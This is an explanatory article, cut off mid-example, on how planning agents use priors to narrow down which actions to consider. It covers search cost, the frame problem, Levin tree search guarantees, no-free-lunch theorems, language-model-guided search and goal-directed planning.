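# Evaluative priors: how planning and problem-solving agents narrow down which actions to consider

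## Why an agent cannot consider every action

An *evaluative prior* is an agent's quick estimate of how much an option is worth considering, made before the agent examines it. The word "prior" comes from probability theory, where it means what someone believes before looking at the evidence. People rely on evaluative priors when they plan a journey or pick a chess move, and computer programs that plan rely on them too, because an agent can nearly always do far more things than it has time to think through. Computer scientists have treated this as a problem about search, psychologists as a problem about which options come to mind, and philosophers as a problem about relevance.

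### Planning a dinner

Suppose a host starts thinking at four o'clock about how to feed six friends who are coming at eight. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including what is in the fridge, how much money the host has and what each person eats. An *action* is anything the host can do next, such as boiling water, walking to the shop or ringing a restaurant. The *action space* is the set of all actions available at that point, including the many the host never thinks of, such as repainting the kitchen. The *branching factor* is the number of actions available at each step. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and the *goal* is the condition the host is trying to bring about, which here is that by eight everyone has hot food they can eat.

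A plan either meets that goal or fails to. For a finer measure, researchers borrow terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve by trial and error. *Reward* is the score an agent receives at a single step, and *value* is the total reward it can expect from a state or action onward. Walking to the shop in the rain has a negative reward and a high value, because it leads to a meal. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the value of a starting state s₀ as

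V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, T is the last step, and E is the average over the ways things might turn out. The value depends on the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. A policy can leave room for chance: *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as a mapping from each state to the probability of selecting each action.

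An agent can estimate an action's value from memory or by thinking ahead. Suppose a host has served lasagne to guests for ten years and they have usually liked it. The host's stored average of how well it went over is a *cached value*, which the host retrieves without thinking about tonight's guests. If the host instead works out that one of tonight's guests cannot eat wheat and would go hungry, the resulting estimate is a *context-specific value*.

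The three or four dinners that the host considers form the *candidate set*, which psychologists call the consideration set. An evaluative prior determines which dinners enter it. Under *hard pruning*, the agent excludes some options entirely, as when the host rules out roasts and all other meat dishes for the night. Under *soft weighting*, the agent considers some options earlier or more often than others but excludes none. If the host's inclinations were expressed as probabilities, say 0.4 for pasta, 0.3 for curry and 0.001 for a soufflé, with the rest spread over other dishes, they would form a *prior policy*, which is an evaluative prior in the form of a probability distribution over actions in each state. Hard pruning and soft weighting can look alike in practice, since a host with ten minutes to decide will probably consider neither the soufflé nor a roast. With an hour, the host may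 consider the soufflé, but the roast stays excluded however long the host thinks.

Hard pruning can discard the best option, a risk that soft weighting avoids. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2026) recalls that programmers brought up on minimax, the classic method of looking ahead in chess, made sure their programs tried every move. Otherwise, a program could miss a deep attack that begins with a harmless-looking move.

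### How fast the possibilities multiply

An agent can rarely check every possible sequence of actions. Suppose a host preparing dinner has 100 actions available at each step, and dinner takes 10 steps. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible sequences. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all.

In general, an agent with b possible actions at each of d steps has bᵈ possible sequences to consider. *Physical Complexity of a Cognitive Artifact* (2025), a study of puzzles, treats branching factor (b) and maximum depth (d) as the two quantities that determine how much work it takes to search a tree of possibilities in the worst case. By the usual estimates, a player has about 35 possible moves at a typical turn in chess and about 250 in Go, so looking ten moves ahead means considering roughly 3 × 10¹⁵ lines of play in chess and 10²⁴ in Go. In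 the dinner example, a computer 100 times as fast could look only one step further.

The count overstates the difficulty in one respect. Chopping the onions and then the garlic leaves the kitchen in the same state as chopping them in the opposite order, so an agent could keep track of states and forget the routes that led to them. But there are also too many states to consider. In *Evaluative Cognition*, the philosopher John Pollock makes this point against Markov decision planners, programs that lay out every state the world might reach and compute the best action for each. He estimates that the universe contains about 10⁷⁸ elementary particles. If each could be in only 16 states, the universe could be in 16 to the power 10⁷⁸ states, a number with more digits than there are particles. He then supposes that only 300 facts matter, each with two possible values (there is butter or there isn't,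 the oven works or it doesn't). That still gives 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 10⁹⁰, which is about a trillion times the number of particles and too many for any agent to store an instruction for each.

The calculation rules out only a policy that lists an action for each state. A short rule such as "if there is no butter, use oil" covers an enormous number of states because it ignores 299 of the 300 facts. The neural networks in modern Go programs also generalise from positions they have encountered to new ones. Pollock accepts that a feasible policy has to assume that most differences between states do not affect what the agent should do. But the agent or its designer then needs some way to tell which differences to ignore, and cannot do so by checking all of them.

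Pollock thinks that generating random plans and keeping the one that scores best is no more feasible than considering the full tree, since there are too many candidates and a random plan is just an arbitrary path through the same tree. In the dinner example, even if a billion of the 10²⁰ sequences ended in a decent meal, a random draw would hit one only about once in a hundred billion tries.

Pollock's argument against choosing plans at random assumes that good plans are rare. A diner can order at random from a good restaurant's menu and eat well because a cook has already ruled out nearly everything the kitchen could make. Pollock objects to sampling plans without any guidance, but random sampling can work when earlier results guide it. Monte Carlo tree search, the method that transformed computer Go in 2006, samples lines of play at random and deliberately leaves out some moves, using the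 results so far to help decide where to look next. Plaat reports that it worked much better in Go than minimax.

Pollock's own remedy is to plan towards goals. If an agent uses a procedure that produces plans for reaching something it values, it can presume in favour of each plan until it finds that the drawbacks outweigh the value of the goal. Pollock imagines someone who wants a dish of vanilla ice cream and has a playful friend who will supply it only if they eat a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle would achieve the goal, but the plan is still poor because ice cream is worth much less after a pickle. An agent therefore needs evaluations both to pick goals and to judge whole plans, including their side effects. Most of Pollock's paper is about where the agent gets these evaluations.

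### Testing a solution and producing one

An agent can have a goal without knowing how to reach it. The host can check at eight o'clock whether everyone has something hot to eat, but that check doesn't help the host decide whether to go to the shop at four. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, based their account of problem solving on this difference between recognizing a solution and finding one. In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), a problem consists of a *test*, which picks out solutions, and a *generator*, which produces possible solutions to test. Someone has a problem when they have the test but their generator does not immediately produce anything that passes it.

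In chess, checkmate is a perfect test for a win, but nobody has a procedure that outputs winning moves. Players therefore generate ordinary moves and judge them by approximate, often mistaken measures.

A better generator of candidate solutions can greatly reduce the work. To solve AX + B = CX + D, one could guess numbers for X and substitute them in until the two sides agreed. A schoolchild instead compares the equation with the form of an answer, "X = something", and subtracts the unwanted CX from both sides, then removes the B, then divides by A − C. Each step leaves the solution unchanged and brings the equation closer to that form. Removing differences from the goal one at a time is called means-ends analysis. The search here has a branching factor of one. Newell and Simon explain the gain by saying that part of the test is built into the generator, so expressions that would fail never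 appear.

This works only where the problem has some structure. If solutions were scattered at random with nothing to mark them, no generator could beat blind guessing, and one agent could outdo another only by luck. Newell and Simon give three conditions: there must be some pattern in where solutions lie, the agent must be able to detect it, and the generator must behave differently depending on what the agent detects. An evaluative prior has to meet the same conditions. The host's leaning towards pasta is useful only because dinners that worked before resemble dinners that will work tonight.

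Newell and Simon turned to strong chess players for evidence that selectivity matters in practice. Programs of the time grew trees that could reach a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. The grandmasters kept their searches small by considering few moves at each position, rather than by looking less far ahead. Newell and Simon concluded that brute force was an unpromising route to good chess. This was too pessimistic, though how far raw speed can replace selectivity depends on the game. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue, which searched ahead and scored the positions it reached, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Plaat describes Go programs as stuck for years around the level of strong amateurs, until AlphaGo, which combined tree search with trained neural networks, beat the top professional Lee Sedol in 2016.

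### Who draws up the list of options

Decision theory is the formal study of rational choice. In its standard form, it takes an agent's options as given and does not cover which ones are worth considering. Under the theory, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. Schwarz (2020) points out in *Objects of Choice* that this leaves the theory incomplete, because someone who knew everything an agent believed and wanted still could not predict its choice without also knowing which alternatives it was comparing.

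Schwarz thinks it is almost right to say that an agent's options are the acts it can perform, but those acts are difficult to describe. Suppose a walker finds a blueberry that, for all the walker knows, might be a poisonous tutsan berry. "Eat a blueberry" cannot be one of the walker's options, because that description rules out poison and would make eating the berry look safe. The descriptions must also distinguish every act from every other, yet a marksman adjusting to the wind chooses among thousands of slightly different postures and could not describe most of them. Schwarz therefore treats options as bare labels, one for each internal state that can set off behaviour, much like a robot's fixed stock of motor commands. The agent learns from experience what tends to follow from each one.

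This settles what belongs in the action space but, if anything, lengthens the list, since Schwarz requires an option for every act the agent could choose to perform. He acknowledges that nobody works with the complete list. A theorist's table for a walker at a fork in the path has rows for "left" and "right", although the walker could also sit down and try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Schwarz thinks such omissions are usually harmless because the missing rows would rarely change the verdict, which seems correct. But the theorist left those rows out without calculating their expected utility, and the theory does not explain how people do this.

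### The regress objection

One argument holds that an agent cannot rule out options on good grounds without looking at all of them. To leave an option out, the agent must judge that it is not worth considering, and that judgment seems to require looking at the option. Filtering would therefore save no work. Adding another filter to choose which options the first should look at raises the same problem.

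The argument comes from a debate about the *frame problem*, which began as a technical puzzle in logic of how to write down what an action changes without also writing down everything it leaves alone. Painting a chair does not move it, but in classical logic a programmer has to state that separately. With M actions and N properties, the programmer needs almost M × N such statements, or nearly 30,000 for 100 actions and 300 properties. Logicians have more or less solved this version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*. Philosophers adopted the name for the broader and still disputed question of how any agent limits its thinking to what is relevant.

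Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* introduces the broader question with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has its spare battery on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. It pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is also on the wagon, and R1 has not worked out that the bomb will come too. Its designers then build R1D1 to deduce the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their next model, R2D1, can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant consequences to a list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off again.

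The robots consider the consequences of a single action, while the dinner host considers which action to take, but the host would also run out of time if, like R2D1, he ruled out irrelevant possibilities one by one. Dennett borrows an example about choosing actions from the computer scientist John McCarthy. Asked how three missionaries and three cannibals can cross a river in a two-seat rowing boat, a solver suggests walking upstream to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. The puzzle-setter could never finish excluding such options one at a time, and an ordinary solver doesn't need to. Dennett concludes that an agent needs a way to work with a small portion of what it knows, one that is "well-chosen, but not chosen by exhaustive consideration."

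An agent can leave an option out without looking at it first, which the regress argument assumes is impossible. The algebra student never has to inspect and reject the wrong values of X, because the student's method doesn't produce them. An evaluative prior avoids the regress if it works the same way, by proposing a few options without examining the rest. The computation it needs then depends on how many options it proposes, not on how many it leaves out.

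An agent can still consider many actions if it evaluates each one quickly. A host who glances at all 100 actions at each of 10 steps, and follows the most promising one each time, makes 1,000 glances, far fewer than the 10²⁰ possible sequences. But the host could not glance at every complete plan, and no agent could glance at every action when there are infinitely many, as in the river puzzle.

A prior can pick out good actions without examining every option only if the necessary work was done earlier. A web search engine can find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin" among several billion in a fraction of a second because it built an index beforehand. Chess masters seem to do something similar. Newell and Simon estimated that a master has to store around 50,000 board patterns, each with suitable moves attached. Prior learning may also help people choose which actions to consider.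 There are about 75 million ways to choose a set of five actions from 100, and in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) treat finding the best set as beyond any realistic agent. They suggest that people instead rely on rules of thumb that they learn over long periods, store, and apply to new tasks.

Not everyone accepts that this solves the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the search engine did not decide that bananas and mandolins were worth looking up together. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that an agent can recognise its context only by features it has already picked out as relevant, and that picking those out requires a wider context, which the agent must recognise in the same way, and so on. Jerry Fodor, another critic, accepted that a limited mind must draw a boundary somewhere, but replied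 that this does not explain how it draws the boundary in the right place.

Fodor's complaint is fair, but it concerns accuracy, whereas the regress argument was about how much work an agent must do. An agent does not have to justify its prior each time it uses it, but it must have acquired, through learning or design, one that fits the situations it meets. How well the prior fits is a matter of fact and can vary between agents. It will sometimes fit badly, as in the programs Dennett discusses that use a stock of stereotyped situations to direct their attention. These programs behave sensibly as long as events follow the stereotype. Otherwise they blunder on, like insects following an instinct, and cannot recover until a designer intervenes.

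## How a prior over actions determines the cost of search

A prior that fits the situation greatly reduces how much an agent has to search, but one that fits badly can be worse than no prior. For a method called Levin tree search, computer scientists have proved an upper limit on the length of the search that depends only on the length of a successful plan and the probability the prior gives it.

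### Levin tree search

Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, designed the method for problems with a single agent, actions whose results are certain, and a goal the agent can recognise when it gets there. They adapted it from Leonid Levin's way of searching through computer programs, published in 1973. Their method needs a prior policy to guide the search.

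The search keeps a list of partial plans. Each has a probability π, which is the product of the prior's probabilities for its actions, and a depth d, which is the number of states it passes through. The starting state counts, so a plan with ten actions has depth 11. The search then runs as follows:

1. Put the empty plan on the list, with d = 1 and π = 1.
2. Take the plan with the lowest d/π off the list.
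3. If that plan reaches the goal, stop.
4. Otherwise *expand* it, which means adding to the list every plan that continues it by one action, and go back to step 2.

If the prior depends only on the current state, the search can also skip a plan that leads to a state it has already reached by a route at least as probable.

Dividing by π favours probable plans, but depth matters too, because a search that always expanded the most probable plan could run for ever. Orseau and colleagues prove this with an abstract tree, which one can picture as a road map. Suppose a route-finding program starts at a junction of two roads, each with a prior probability of 1/2. The left road is an endless motorway with no exits. Driving on is the only action there, so the route's probability stays at 1/2 however long it gets. The right road leads to a corner with two equally probable streets, one of which contains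 the destination, so the route there has a probability of 1/4. A program that always expanded the most probable route would follow the motorway for ever. In Levin tree search, the cost of the motorway route rises with each stretch, from 4 to 6 to 8 and so on. The route to the destination costs 3 ÷ 1/4 = 12, so the program tries at most five stretches of motorway before reaching it.

Orseau and colleagues prove that the number of plans N that the search expands before it reaches a goal satisfies

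N ≤ min d(n)/π(n)

where the minimum is over all plans n that reach a goal. The proof is short. Call that minimum c. Adding an action makes a plan longer and never makes it more probable, so d/π always rises as a plan grows, and the search takes plans in order of cost. Every plan it expands before succeeding therefore has d/π ≤ c, or d ≤ cπ. These plans form a tree, and each one lies on the path to one of the tree's tips. A tip at depth d has d plans on its path, counting itself and the empty plan, so the tree contains no more plans than the sum of its tips' depths. That sum is at most c times the sum of the tips' probabilities. No tip is a continuation of another, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, and the tree contains at most c plans.

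No search method can do much better on every problem with the same prior. In *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees*, Orseau and Lelis (2021) prove that any search method, given any prior whose probabilities sum to one at each step, must expand nearly d/π plans on some problems.

### What a wrong prior costs

The dinner host from earlier had 100 actions available at each of 10 steps. Suppose only one sequence of actions produces a dinner. Under a uniform prior, each action has a probability of 0.01 and that sequence has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the limit is 11 × 10²⁰, or about 10²¹, expansions. If the prior instead gives the right action a probability of 0.5 at every step, the limit is 11 × 2¹⁰, or 11,264, which makes the search manageable even though the host is never sure which action is right.

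The same multiplication raises the limit when the prior favours the wrong actions. If the prior gives the right action a probability of only 0.001 at each step, the limit rises to about 10³¹, or ten billion times the limit for a uniform prior. Giving the right action a probability of zero is hard pruning, and if this happens at even one of the ten steps, there is no limit, however good the prior is at the other nine. The search will never try the plan, however long it runs, and can succeed only if some other plan also reaches the goal.

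An agent can protect against such mistakes by mixing its prior with a uniform one. Suppose the host weights the original prior 90% and the uniform prior 10% at each step. The right action's probability then falls from 0.5 to 0.451 where the prior was good, and rises from 0 to 0.001 where the prior had given it no probability.

| Original prior's probability for the right action | Limit without mixing | Limit with 10% uniform |
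|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at all ten steps | 11,264 | about 31,600 |
| 0.5 at nine steps, 0 at one | none | about 14 million |
| 0.5 at eight steps, 0 at two | none | about 6.4 billion |

Mixing nearly triples the limit when the prior is good, and makes the problem solvable when the prior has one gap. Each further gap multiplies the limit by about 450, so mixing protects against only a few gaps. A host who expected fewer mistakes could mix in only 1%. That would raise the limit by about a tenth, to 12,400, when the prior is good, but a single gap would raise it to about 62 million.

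The longer the plan, the more a uniform share raises the limit on search effort, because it dilutes the prior at every step. Over 100 steps, mixing in 10% would multiply the limit by about 30,000. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest mixing in less as the plan gets longer. In one version of their scheme, the uniform share is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. Over 100 steps, this multiplies the limit for a good prior by at most 101, but the search takes longer to recover from the prior's mistakes late in the plan.

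An agent can also mix whole plans instead of single actions, so that a plan's probability is, for example, 90% of what the prior gives it plus 10% of what the uniform prior gives it. When the prior is good, this raises the limit less, from 11,264 to only about 12,500. It also guarantees that, however bad the prior is, the limit is at most ten times what it would be with a uniform prior. But it doesn't help when the prior omits even one action in the plan, because the plan then gets all its probability from the uniform prior, which puts the limit at about 10²². Which kind of mixing is better therefore depends on whether the agent expects its prior to be wrong occasionally or throughout.

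The limit is somewhat loose, because the proof counts a plan's early steps again for every tip that shares them. *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) avoids most of this repetition by instead ranking plans by the sum of 1/π for the plan and each of its beginnings. In the dinner example, this lowers the limit from 11,264 to 2,047. With a uniform prior, the new limit equals the number of plans with ten actions or fewer, about 1.01 × 10²⁰.

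### Why no prior suits every problem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that no search method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. The agent has a finite set of options and learns an option's score only by testing it. A problem is any assignment of scores to options. A search method is any rule that picks the next untested option based on the results so far.

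Suppose the options are curry, pasta and pizza, and each can turn out well or badly. There are eight possible problems. A host who tries curry first finds that it turns out well in four of them. In the four where it turns out badly, pasta turns out well in two and pizza turns out well in two, so the failed curry gives no reason to try one before the other. The same holds for any number of options and scores. Wolpert and Macready's theorem is that, for any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

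∑ P(y | f, m, a₁) = ∑ P(y | f, m, a₂)

where y is the list of scores found after testing m different options and each sum runs over every possible problem f. If a method beats random search on some problems, it must lose to random search on the rest. Even a program that always moves downhill finds high peaks as quickly, on this average, as one that climbs.

Every method does equally well on average. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, report that if n of X options are good, finding a good one takes an average of (X + 1)/(n + 1) tests. With 100 dishes, one of them good, that is 50.5 tests.

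Levin's limit involves a similar trade-off because the probabilities of all the complete plans sum to at most one, so a prior can make some plans more probable only by making others less probable. If each of the host's 10²⁰ plans were equally likely to be the right one, no prior would give a lower average limit than the uniform prior.

The obvious objection is that real problems are not drawn at random from all possible problems. Most possible assignments of scores have no pattern. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) calls this objection fundamental, since the full set contains a great many "unnatural" functions that would never come up in practice.

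Igel and Toussaint make the objection precise. For a set of equally likely problems, the theorem holds exactly when shuffling the scores among the options always produces another problem in the set. Of the 255 sets that can be formed from the eight dinner problems, only 15 meet this condition. This count proves little by itself, because real problems are not random sets, but Igel and Toussaint have a better argument. In most practical problems some options are neighbours, and neighbouring options have fairly similar scores. For example, adding a little more salt rarely turns the best possible soup into the worst. Any set of problems that rules out such extreme jumps between neighbours doesn't meet the condition, because shuffling the scores can create them, so some search methods can do better on it than others.

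The objection refutes the claim that all search methods are equally good in practice, but it doesn't show which method is better. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that a method's expected performance depends on how well it does on each problem and how likely each problem is. Knowing only that some problems are more likely than others gives no reason to prefer one method to another. The method has to do well on the likely problems, so a prior over actions can save work only if it matches the problems the agent will meet.

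An agent might try to find a matching prior by checking which priors have worked before. Wolpert argues that this also rests on an assumption. Over all possible problems, a scientist who always chooses the method with the worst record on held-out data does as well on new cases as one who chooses the method with the best record. Choosing the best record is still right in practice because the world has so far been regular enough for past success to be informative. The theorem also covers only agents that learn about options by testing them. An agent that can work out what an action does, or compare an unfinished plan with its goal, has information that the theorem does not account for.

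### Tests on puzzles

In 2018, Orseau and colleagues tested Levin tree search on 1,000 computer-generated levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The prior was a neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. The network solved about two thirds of the levels when it played each one once without search. Levin tree search with a uniform prior solved 88 levels within 100,000 expansions per level. With the network as its prior, it solved all 1,000, using 6.6 million expansions in total.

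LAMA, a leading general-purpose planner that relies on estimates of the distance to the goal, also solved every level and needed only 3.15 million expansions. Levin tree search needed more because of two levels, which took it about 3.9 million expansions. On the other 998, it used about 2.7 million against LAMA's 3.1 million. Orseau and colleagues suspect the cause was the network's training, in which it had learned only from the easier levels that it could solve without search. When they mixed in 1% uniform probability, Levin tree search's total fell from 6.6 to 5.0 million expansions. The easier levels took longer, but the hardest ones took much less time.

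Another method draws complete plans at random from the prior, without keeping a list. With 200 draws per level, it solved 881 levels. Random draws do badly when only one plan works, but they can do far better than Levin tree search when many plans work. If half of all plans of a certain length reach the goal, a few draws will probably find one, while Levin tree search may try every shorter plan first.

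Later work kept the search and improved the prior. In *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023), Orseau, Hutter and Lelis trained priors to minimize d/π on puzzles the search had already solved, so training aimed directly at shortening the search. Their priors combined many simple predictors, each using only a small part of the puzzle. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, Levin tree search with an earlier neural network had solved 9 of 1,000 test puzzles. With the new prior it solved all of them, in about 5,700 expansions each. On Rubik's cube it needed about 500 expansions on average, compared with roughly 600,000 for DeepCubeA, an earlier system. However, DeepCubeA searched for short solutions, and its solutions averaged 22 moves, compared with 82 for Levin tree search.

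### Language models as priors

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word, so it already has a prior over what to write next. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) uses these probabilities to guide Levin tree search. In the paper, an action is a "thought", a short piece of text such as one move in a puzzle, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

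There are too many possible thoughts to list, so the program samples up to three at each expansion and drops duplicates. This hard pruning weakens the guarantee. Pendurkar and Sharon prove that the number of expansions is at most the lowest d/π among the finished answers that remain in the sampled tree, and that the number of thoughts generated is at most three times that. If the samples leave out a step that every correct answer needs, the search cannot find a correct answer. The program also stops at the first finished answer without checking it, so the guarantee does not cover whether the answer is right.

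The program has to keep the model's original probabilities after sampling. Suppose the model assigns the same low probability to each of three sampled thoughts. If the program rescaled these probabilities to sum to one, each thought would get 1/3 and might rank above a thought elsewhere in the tree to which the model gave a higher probability.

Pendurkar and Sharon compared the method mainly with guided depth-first search, which follows the most promising thought as far as it goes before backing up. They tested four small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on stacking blocks, answering logic questions and sorting five numbers. They measured the budget in thoughts generated. In the blocks and logic tasks, depth-first search also used the model to rate each thought, so each thought counted twice toward the budget.

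The main comparison used a budget high enough for depth-first search to finish an answer to every problem. Levin tree search did at least as well in every case. With the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 70.4% of the logic questions correctly, against 49.0% for depth-first search. It solved 33.3% of two-step block problems, against 20.0%, and 6.5% of twelve-step ones, against 0%. The two methods tied at 47% on sorting. Since depth-first search had enough budget to finish, it probably scored lower because it committed too early. If the model gives a wrong first step a slightly higher probability than the right one, depth-first search follows the wrong step to a finished answer and stops, while Levin tree search can switch to another first step as the plan gets longer and less probable. Early commitment sometimes helps when the budget is tight. On four-step block problems with a budget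 of 15 thoughts, depth-first search did slightly better.

The low scores on long problems show the limits of better search. With the smallest model, both methods solved 8.9% of the two-step block problems. When a model gives the right steps very low probabilities, or never samples them, searching in a different order makes little difference.

Pendurkar and Sharon also studied *temperature*, a setting that controls how sharply a model favours its preferred tokens. The model gives each token i a raw score ℓᵢ, and the token's probability at temperature τ is proportional to e^(ℓᵢ/τ). A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The rate at which a token's probability changes with temperature is

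(pᵢ/τ²) × (average score − ℓᵢ)

where the average weights each token's score by its probability. If the right token scores above average, raising the temperature makes it less probable. When this is true all along the path to the answer, a higher temperature therefore raises d/π and lengthens the guaranteed search. Pendurkar and Sharon also state a maximum for how fast the limit can rise, but their proof assumes a minimum gap between the scores where it needs a maximum one, so only the direction is secure.

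In tests on four-step block problems, where the model is often wrong, the researchers varied the temperature used to rank plans but kept the sampling the same. At a temperature of 0.01, the program solved 4.5% of the problems within 5 seconds but only about 8.5% within 20. At temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5, it solved fewer than 4% within 5 seconds and between 10.5% and 12% within 20. At 2.0, it solved only about 2% within 20 seconds. A moderate temperature slows the search at first but lets the program solve more problems if it has time to recover from the model's mistakes.

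### Adding distance and checkpoints

A prior over actions indicates which action to try next, but not how much of the plan remains. Orseau and Lelis add this information in *policy-guided heuristic search*, using a *heuristic*, an estimate h of the distance from a state to the goal. The simplest version of their method ranks plans by (d + h)/π, so when two plans are equally long and equally probable, the search first expands the one that seems closer to the goal. If h never overestimates the distance, the guarantee is at least as good as that of Levin tree search, but overestimates can make it worse.

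Another version also estimates how improbable the finished plan will be. If a plan is halfway to the goal and has a probability of 1/32, this version treats the second half as about as improbable as the first, which gives a final probability of about 1/1,024. Orseau and Lelis tested it with learned priors and heuristics on three kinds of puzzle. In Sokoban, it averaged 1,522 expansions, compared with 2,640 for Levin tree search. It solved all 1,000 sliding-tile puzzles, while Levin tree search solved 9. On puzzles from the video game *The Witness*, where a good heuristic was hard to learn, it averaged 782 expansions, compared with 520 for Levin tree search.

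*Rerooting* uses signs of progress to split a search into shorter ones. Suppose a host with a uniform prior could recognise a half-finished dinner after five steps. The host could find that state in about 10¹⁰ expansions, then start a new search there and finish in about 10¹⁰ more. The total is about 2 × 10¹⁰ expansions instead of 10²⁰, because the numbers for the two halves are added instead of multiplied.

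In practice an agent can't be sure which signs to trust, so the method that Orseau and colleagues introduced in 2024 starts a separate Levin search from every state it visits and divides its effort among them, giving larger weights to promising states. Orseau and colleagues prove that the number of expansions grows roughly in proportion to the number of misleading signs. If 1,000 states looked like a half-finished dinner and only one led to a meal, the host would need at most about 10¹³ expansions, still ten million times fewer than 10²⁰. If there were endless misleading signs and all had equal weights, the search might never succeed. If each new sign instead gets a weight equal to its share of all the signs so far, the search needs at most a logarithmic factor more expansions than ordinary Levin tree search, however bad the signs are.

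Orseau and colleagues left open how to set the weights. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, tried two methods and a combination of them. The first method groups closely connected states, such as the positions within a room, and gives more weight to states in small groups, so the search concentrates on newly reached areas. The second gives more weight to states that a learned heuristic estimates to be near the goal.

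The tests covered 100 problems in each of three domains and 1,000 Sokoban levels. In CraftWorld, where the player gathers materials and makes tools, the combined method needed about 1,350 expansions on average and plain Levin tree search needed about 306,000. In BoulderDash, where the player collects diamonds to open an exit, the combined method solved all 100 problems and plain Levin tree search solved 10. These gaps overstate the benefit of rerooting during the tests, because each method trained its own prior on the problems it managed to solve, and methods that ran out of training time went into the tests with poorly trained priors. In Sokoban, where every method solved all the levels, the combined method needed 1,736 expansions and plain Levin tree search needed 1,914. Either source of weights on its own did worse than plain Levin tree search, at about 2,600.

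## Deriving candidate actions from the goal

The priors in the puzzle tests came from training on many earlier problems. A goal can supply a prior without any training, because an agent that knows what it wants to change can look for actions that would change it. Pollock's remedy for random planning relies on this kind of search.

### Reducing differences

In 1959, Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw introduced the General Problem Solver, a program that finds candidate actions by means-ends analysis, the method the algebra student used earlier. Their previous program had only proved theorems. According to KubeDojo's online history *The Logic Theorist and GPS*, they wanted to find out whether one reusable design could describe problem solving in general.

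The program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an *operator*, an action or rule that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator's conditions do not hold yet, the program makes meeting them a new goal and works on it in the same way. A dinner host who has no ingredients would consider driving to the shop and, if the car keys were missing, looking for them. The host would not consider repainting the kitchen, because that reduces none of these differences.

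*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, an online summary, reproduces part of the program's work on a logic problem. The program had reached "(P or Q) and R" and needed "(Q or P) and R". It detected a difference in the left-hand parts, applied a rule that swaps the two sides of an "or", and got the formula it needed. Earlier, it had rejected a subgoal because it was no easier than one it already had. This check helps prevent the program from accumulating ever harder subgoals.

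Several operators may reduce the same difference, and means-ends analysis alone does not determine which to try. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, accepts means-ends analysis as a general description of human thinking but adds that rules must have strengths. Without strengths, the theory cannot explain why people's behaviour varies or why they improve with practice.

The method also has difficulty when an agent has to undo part of the goal it has already achieved. Suppose block A should end up on B, and B on C. If A is already on B but B is still on the table, the agent must take A off to move B, which makes the state less like the goal.

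### Working backwards

In *goal regression*, an agent starts from the goal, finds an action that would achieve part of it, and treats whatever that action requires as the new goal. It stops when everything it requires is already true. Planning programs commonly describe an action a by its preconditions pre(a), the facts it makes true, add(a), and the facts it makes false, del(a). If a makes at least one fact in the goal G true and none of them false, the new goal is

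G′ = (G − add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

An agent can work backward from its goal and consider only actions that supply something it needs. To have hot pasta on the table, the host must serve cooked pasta. Cooking it takes dry pasta and boiling water, so those become the new goals, and the host keeps working backward to what is in the kitchen at four o'clock. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) gives the example of a table with hundreds of blocks, where the goal is to put block A on block B and the only useful first move is to pick up A.

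Regression saves little when many actions would achieve the same thing. If the goal is just "hot food", the host still has dozens of dishes to choose from. Regression can also produce impossible goals, such as being at the shop while stirring a sauce at home, and the agent wastes effort on these unless it can recognise that they are impossible.

### Solving an easier problem first

Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, searches forwards from the current state but gets its candidate actions by working backwards through an easier version of the problem. In this *relaxed* problem, actions have their usual preconditions and make the same facts true, but they never make anything false, so a host who spends money still has it. In the business software that *SAP Speaks PDDL* (2014) describes, a relaxed plan can archive a customer's quote at the start and still process it afterwards.

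A computer can solve the relaxed problem in time that grows polynomially with the number of actions and facts, while no efficient method exists for planning in general. Finding the shortest relaxed plan is still hard, so FF uses a reasonably short one.

Suppose a robot with two grippers must deliver two balls from room A to room B. It is in room A and already holds both balls. It can move to room B, drop ball 1 or drop ball 2. FF works forwards and then backwards:

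1. At the start, the robot is in A and holds both balls.
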